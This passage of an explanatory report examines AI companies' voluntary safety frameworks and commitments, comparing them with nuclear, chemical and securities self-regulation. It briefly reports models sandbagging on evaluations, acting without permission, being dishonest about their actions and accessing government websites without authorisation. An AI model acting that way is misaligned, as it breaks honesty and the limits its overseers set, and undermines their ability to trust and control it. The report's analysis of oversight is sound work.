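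A likely reason for these results is that the auditors certified management systems. They checked that a company had procedures for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the standard set no limit on emissions. An AI auditor who confirmed that a developer had followed its own testing procedure, without checking whether the procedure was adequate, would have the same problem. The accident study also covers the years before certification, so Responsible Care's best result came when companies were still assessing themselves.

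### Securities: NASD and FINRA

Congress gave American stockbrokers a much tougher form of self-regulation. Since 1934 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has supervised self-regulatory organisations, industry bodies that make and enforce rules for their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became one in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

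A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA writes rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and staff supervision, subject to SEC approval. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes are opened to public comment first and often take a few months.

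FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine or suspend a firm, make it repay customers, or bar it from the business permanently. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Industry fees fund most of FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

Brokers must join FINRA, so researchers cannot compare its members with similar brokers outside it, and most of the evidence on its performance concerns scandals. In 1994 researchers reported that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which FINRA's predecessor NASD both owned and policed, were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more varied governing boards, with seats for the public. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers.

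According to Thomas, the SEC has consistently concluded that self-regulation's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risks of industry capture and protectionism. The SEC has a stake in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to do much more of the work itself. Thomas also proposes a similar body for AI. The odd-eighths affair at least shows that the power to punish is not enough, because NASD had that power and its members' pricing still went unchallenged until outsiders exposed it.

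### Does self-policing need legal pressure?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when individual factories' commitments to police themselves led to better compliance, using data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep these commitments when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions.

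These findings complicate the case for regulatory threats. Threats may persuade companies to sign up, but companies that sign under duress may do little to follow through. Steady surveillance seems to work differently, perhaps because it reassures companies that their rivals are also complying. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on companies' own motivation to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

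Companies with poor compliance records were also much less likely to follow through on their commitments. Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal toxic releases, but the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities, which is sensible for those with good records but removes some of the surveillance that made the commitments credible.

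### Five conditions, and how far AI meets them

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care, before certification | FINRA | AI industry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 utilities | 160 members among about 1,500 firms (1996) | More than 3,000 | Perhaps a dozen leading developers |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate, with fierce competition |
| Expert inspection | Teams of about 20, every two years | None; companies assessed themselves | Examinations by FINRA | Patchy and mostly by agreement |
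| Power to expel or fine | Mainly indirect, through peers, insurers and the NRC | Expulsion, never used | Fines, suspensions and permanent bans | No industry body can fine a developer |
| Regulator behind the scheme | NRC | No agency enforced the codes | SEC | Some states and the EU; little at US federal level |

The AI industry is small enough for defections to be noticed. This matters most when a scheme is voluntary; FINRA can manage thousands of members because the law compels them to join. But a group of a dozen may hesitate to punish its largest member, whose departure could wreck the scheme. The analogy with INPO also fails for foreign developers, who may be able to reach American customers over the internet without joining an American scheme, whereas a reactor that serves those customers needs an American licence.

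Shared reputation was an unusually strong motive for self-regulation in the nuclear industry. Operators depended on government permission to run their plants, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out, so one utility's accident could threaten everyone's business. AI developers need no general licence, and an accident at one might send its customers to another. Utilities also competed less than AI developers do, which made it easier to help a struggling plant. An AI developer that explains a safety technique to a rival may reveal something about how its models work.

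A shared reputation can also encourage companies to improve their image instead of their conduct. Pollution hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging their image, whereas overfishing directly hurts the people who fish. King and Lenox argue that a trade association in the chemical companies' position can protect its members by improving public perception without reducing pollution. AI companies could be tempted to do the same, especially with risks that have not yet caused visible harm.

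Expert inspections like INPO's would be harder to carry out in AI than in nuclear power. The people who best understand a leading AI model often work for its developer or a direct competitor, so borrowing inspectors from other companies would create conflicts of interest that utilities largely avoided. INPO's teams also knew what a well-run reactor looked like, while evaluators still disagree about which tests would show that an AI model is safe. A reactor changes little in the two years between visits, but an AI developer may release several models in that time.

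Outsiders would also struggle to measure the results. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few others have to publish such detailed figures. AI has no equivalent of the Toxic Release Inventory, in which harms are reported every year for each site on a common scale. A programme that made AI developers less careful could therefore run for years before anyone showed that it was having that effect.

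The AI industry is weakest on sanctions. Thomas reports that, as of April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that coordinates work on risk. The forum has no statutory authority, and membership is voluntary. Expulsion might embarrass a developer, but would not stop it from selling its models. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had no power to shut a reactor either, but it could give a plant a bad grade that affected its insurance, or take its concerns to an agency that could close the plant.

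King and Lenox borrow Rees's phrase for that agency, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". California, Illinois and the EU have less powerful regulators of this kind for AI. The US federal government has used export controls against particular models, but no federal agency has a standing power to inspect developers and act on a bad report from an industry body. If Short and Toffel's results carry over to AI, routine inspection of every developer would do more to make companies keep their promises than an occasional drastic intervention against one.

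## What do AI companies promise in their safety frameworks?

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If safeguards could not do that, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

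This promise covers development as well as release, so a company could break it with a model it never released. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has exceeded them. The signatories also agreed to make someone responsible for carrying out the framework, and to be open about how they carry it out unless that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

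The three best-known frameworks predate the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. Most other developers published theirs later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

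### From a list of risks to a decision

Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps.

1. **List the severe risks.** Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy.
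2. **Set capability thresholds.** A threshold describes something a model could do that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon.
3. **Test the model.** Evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do, because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.
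4. **Apply safeguards.** Filters can block dangerous requests, while security measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run it without any filters. Companies also monitor models for harmful actions that no user asked for.
5. **Decide whether to go ahead.** Someone in the company judges whether the safeguards are good enough for further development, internal use or public release.
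6. **Report and revise.** The company publishes some of its findings and updates the framework as it learns more.

In principle, once a model reaches a certain level of danger, these steps require the company to have matching safeguards or stop. But companies have left themselves room for judgement at almost every step.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions. OpenAI has published two versions of its framework and announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the second. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

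| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that resists control |
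| Lower biological threshold | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using a weapon | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add to expected severe harm |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
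| If safeguards fall short | Promises to delay only in certain competitive conditions | No release at the "High" threshold; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No external release until an internal review accepts the case for safety |
| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board | OpenAI, which keeps a change log | Google DeepMind |

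Anthropic's safety framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's has two. A model's hacking ability could therefore trigger OpenAI's strictest rules without reaching any threshold in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic manages cyber risks through other policies.

The companies also set different thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, if automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration looks likely. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

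OpenAI and Anthropic have both used fixed baselines for some biological thresholds. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A company that compared each new model only with its predecessor could miss a dangerous total increase made up of many small, apparently harmless steps.

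Google DeepMind's latest revision adds "tracked capability levels" in some domains, which come before the critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025, later updated). Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level leads to a proportionate assessment and safeguards. The revision also raises the security standard for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups.

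### What happened to the promise to pause?

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Its safety policy included a version of this promise until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it does not promise to take the industry-wide measures alone.

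Anthropic says it changed its policy because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change.

The new version contains three commitments tied to competitors:

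- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their overall protection.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

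Anthropic's commitment to match competitors applies only if all of them meet the standard, so one careless developer, or one too secretive for Anthropic to judge, would release Anthropic from it. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. This clarifies its position but adds no obligation, since any company may pause when it likes.

Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise too. In 2023 it committed to define its fourth safety level, including the tests that would give warning of it, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without publishing detailed warning tests for the fourth. Anthropic had withdrawn the commitment two months earlier, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.

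Under the 2026 revisions, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals against which it grades itself. In October 2026 it reported meeting one goal early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared the results with those of outside hackers competing for rewards. The goal was specific and had a deadline, which makes it easier to check than most of the policy's wording. But Anthropic calls these goals public targets, not "hard commitments".

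OpenAI still has a written rule about halting development. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed it to continue developing a model only if the model's risk, after safeguards, was below critical. The current version requires a halt at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt can end. When the revision appeared, an outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at this threshold.

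In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, but let other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI linked these steps partly to a July incident in which another of its models exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

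On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released Astra as its first Critical model, with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The episode shows that a company will sometimes accept costly delays when no law requires them. It also shows how much can happen between "halt" and "release" when the same company writes the standard and decides whether it has met it.

OpenAI's framework also has a clause about competitors, under which the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, warning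 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight included conditions for halting development, and all twelve described how the company would update its policy.

### A model that might help design a pathogen

If Anthropic trains a model that might help a well-funded laboratory create a new biological weapon, version 3.4 of its policy requires it to decide whether the model has crossed its higher biological threshold. The threshold concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The model crosses the threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need, and if the result could be a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19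 or worse.

No one can safely run that experiment, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from other tasks, and it has not decided in advance which results would count. When it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, 13 of 16 participants in one exercise involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed the decision.

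If Anthropic decides that its hypothetical model has crossed the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for the lower biological threshold, including filters, access controls and measures against theft. It also promises to extend these protections to more kinds of use. This promise covers only the most likely routes to a weapon, and Anthropic chooses which uses to include.

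Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is much stricter. A developer should have a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop most attacks by leading state hackers, and Anthropic does not promise to reach it unilaterally.

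If the security team then reported that a foreign intelligence service could probably steal the model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would weigh this risk against the model's benefits and could still approve its release. They might argue that competitors' models already pose a similar danger, so releasing this one would add little risk. If that argument played "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve the risk report, but the policy does not define a major role.

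Anthropic has made two promises to delay that are linked to its competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic reserves for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a pandemic might not cross that threshold, so neither promise would necessarily apply to it. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider holding such a model back, and it might well do so, but its policy would not require it to.

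After releasing a model, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis if it judged the model significantly more capable than those it had already analysed. It could redact sensitive details but would have to disclose each redaction. An outside review would be compulsory only if the trust asked for one, or if the report was heavily redacted and covered a highly capable model. Anthropic could also change the threshold, as it did in May 2026 to better match the threat it was worried about.

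The threshold for automated research is also open to dispute. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it decided that the model had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz objected, and he cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps 3. They may disagree partly about what to measure, because faster research does not necessarily speed up overall progress by the same amount.

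### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on every criterion and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

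Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it is for a version that still included the promise to pause.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
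| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because they concentrated on familiar categories such as weapons and hacking. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control over an AI system, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

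Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, so these percentages do not measure how safe the companies are. Scoring also involved judgement. Some of the same researchers had helped write the earlier work that the benchmark came from, so a company might reasonably dispute what a perfect score should require. The benchmark is also demanding because it draws on established industries such as nuclear power, where engineers have decades of operating experience that AI developers lack.

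The comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median score.

### Should companies make firmer promises?

Anthropic's first year under its own policy provides some of the best evidence for flexible wording. The policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this schedule pushed its teams to test often rather than develop better methods. The policy also called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. This requirement gave the public little protection because Anthropic's techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, as the company explains in its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

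The case for flexibility about pausing, by contrast, depends on what competitors do. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee defending the change in a personal capacity wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments.

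In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He prefers legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. As a voluntary first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Because the wait is a fixed number of days, outsiders could at least understand the promise and an auditor could check it.

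Critics reply that a commitment is most useful when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on Anthropic's earlier promises, and that breaking them made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He credits the company with announcing the change in advance. But a warning in the small print that a promise may change does not fully answer his complaint if the company benefited from people believing the promise.

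Clauses about competitors could also weaken standards across the industry. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, and two others have each promised only to remain more protective than the worst competitor. Those two could relax their rules without breaking their promises, and all three models would then be less safe than the two companies had originally planned. OpenAI sets other conditions that make this less likely, such as announcing the change and judging that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk, but OpenAI also makes that judgement itself.

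The immaturity of the science is a much better reason for flexible tests than for vague responsibilities. Researchers may not know which biology test should stop a release, but a company can decide who has the power to stop it and who checks that the process was followed. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and that seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

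## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary commitments and broken a few, but outsiders cannot check many of the rest. The record is hard to judge partly because people use "kept" to mean three different things: that a company published evidence of what it did (disclosure), that it did what it promised (compliance), or that it behaved differently because of the promise (effect). A company can comply without publishing evidence, and one that does publish evidence might have acted the same way without the promise.

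### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

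The commitments were narrow. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Read literally, neither applied to models already on the market. The administration also set up no way to monitor the commitments. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger (2026) that officials knew pledges alone would not be enough, so Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump revoked the order, but the commitments stayed in place.

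Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The table gives the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have insiders and outside experts attack models to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses | 35% |
| Information sharing | Work towards sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
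| Model weight security | Limit access to weights, store them securely and watch for insider threats | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Content provenance | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety test results | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, protect privacy and children, and empower safety teams | 55% |
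| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public | 35% |

### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

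The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple came last with four (13 per cent). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the early signatories' businesses better.

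Companies did worst on protecting model weights. In the study's detailed scores, ten companies got zero and the average was 23 per cent. In its text, the number of zeros is eleven, and in its summary the average is 17 per cent. The figures differ because Palantir gets full marks in the detailed scores. Those scores are probably right, since the study's overall average of 53.3 per cent is correct only if Palantir's points are counted. Without them, it would be 52.7 per cent.

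A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to withhold security details that could help thieves. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published evidence, so the others could probably have revealed more.

High scores also need careful reading. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for content provenance, but many did so without having to do anything, because eight of the sixteen made no audio or image models. Excluding those eight companies' provenance scores lowers the overall average to 50 per cent. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same commitment. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-protection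 groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

Companies have sometimes judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public releases. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

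### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

The central Seoul promise is much easier to check, because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

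The number of companies without a framework depends a little on what qualifies as one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework and six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The number missing is six if those two documents count as frameworks, and eight otherwise.

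The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence collected until 3 June 2026, but it covers only nine companies, seven of them signatories. It found published frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) and Mistral had still not published one 16 months after the deadline. Mistral may have a private one, since it has signed the EU code of practice, which also calls for a safety framework, but that would not fulfil the Seoul promise to publish.

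Publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it. The index describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but it bases this on Anthropic's own answers to a survey.

### Late, missing and disputed safety reports

xAI provides the clearest example of a broken promise. It met the Seoul deadline with a draft made up largely of placeholders and published a fuller framework six months later, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. That version ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time.

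xAI's explanation, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes from the company's report on the model, was that Grok Code Fast 1 was meant for programming and was unlikely to become a general-purpose assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". That might be a reason to write a different rule for programming models, but xAI had not written one. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also concluded from company documents that xAI had violated its policy.

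The case of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model from February 2026, is less clear-cut. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "High". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. The company admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

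OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence, so its defence rested on its own reading of an unclear rule and on indirect tests of whether the rule applied. Companies have a strong incentive to find that a model falls below a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

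By September 2026 the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of a simpler omission, releasing models without publishing risk tiers for them. In May, OpenAI had published a framework to meet its legal duties, separate from its older Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that under the new framework OpenAI would assign each new model a risk tier in four areas, including loss of control. The models it then released without published tiers were GPT-5.6, in preview and in full, followed by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance with California's law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but that older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have worked out the tiers privately, and a regulator could ask to see them.

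The dispute over Google concerns which model it had tested. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. It first told the Midas Project that its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that further tests had shown the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, but this is an inference from the timing and the scores.

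Companies have also been slow to report incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and testing. Australia learned of this only in September, through an email to a public mailbox, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. The delay did not clearly break the 2023 commitments, because companies had agreed only to "work toward" sharing information with governments.

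OpenAI has also withheld a model that fell short of its own standard. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model sometimes acted without permission and was not always honest about what it had done. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Outside pressure may have contributed to the decision, since the announcement came a day before the White House accord and while Florida was seeking a court order against OpenAI.

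These cases cannot show how often companies break their promises. The Midas Project, which raised several of them, looks for violations and has no reason to list every model that a company released properly. Breaches of precise promises are also much easier to prove, so a count of proven breaches would make companies with vague promises look better. Anyone could compare xAI's score of 71.9 per cent with its limit of 50, but no score could prove that a company had failed to "protect children" in general. Stelling and colleagues likewise found the twelve frameworks they assessed too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

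Judging companies only by whether they comply with their current commitments would reward them for weakening a promise before it became inconvenient, because they could still comply fully with the commitments that remained. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

### Did the promises change what companies did?

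Compliance scores do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for evidence of what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, at least six months before any of them signed, so a company could score points for things it was already doing. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers.

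The Seoul commitments allow a rough comparison between companies that signed and companies that did not. In the Future of Life Institute's sample, five of the seven signatories had published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had. This gap probably overstates the effect of signing, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the summit, though Google DeepMind did so only days before and may have had the summit in mind. Of the other four signatories, two published a framework and two did not. Alibaba and DeepSeek are also Chinese, and the one Chinese signatory in the sample had no framework either, so nationality explains their lack of a framework just as well as not signing does.

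The timing of the frameworks provides a little more evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. More than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline probably prompted some of them. But the EU was also finishing its code of practice that year, and California passed SB 53 in September, so companies soon had other reasons to write frameworks.

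A sound test would measure a specific practice before and after companies signed, at signatories and at similar companies that did not sign. Suppose the share of signatories with an insider-threat programme rose from 40 to 70 per cent, while the share among similar non-signatories rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The signatories improved by 30 percentage points, but the non-signatories' progress suggests that 20 of those would have come anyway, so the estimated effect of signing is 10 points. Inspectors would need to verify the programmes, because signing might lead companies to publicise their work without changing it. A further study would have to test whether the programmes prevented thefts.

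AI has too few leading developers for a comparison between companies that sign voluntary commitments and those that don't to work well. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared more than 3,000 chemical plants, whereas only about a dozen companies build frontier models. Companies that refuse to sign may still improve their practices because they face the same public pressure and fear the same laws as those that sign.

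Wang and colleagues come closest to such a test for AI because they applied the same published criteria to every signatory, but their study has no baseline from before the commitments and no companies that did not sign. Researchers could fill part of this gap by applying the 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023 and to developers that never signed. Wang and colleagues also recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they changed anything as a result. An auditor could check the reported actions against a company's records. It would be harder to check whether the commitment changed anything, because few companies write down what they would have done without it.

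## What can be done when a company breaks a voluntary promise?

A developer that breaks a voluntary safety promise may also have broken an older, more general law, for example by misleading customers or investors, carelessly causing an injury, or breaching a contract. By early December 2026, regulators, states and customers had used several of these laws against AI companies, but apparently no court had held a developer liable for breaking a safety promise.

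### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, with fines if the company later breaks the order.

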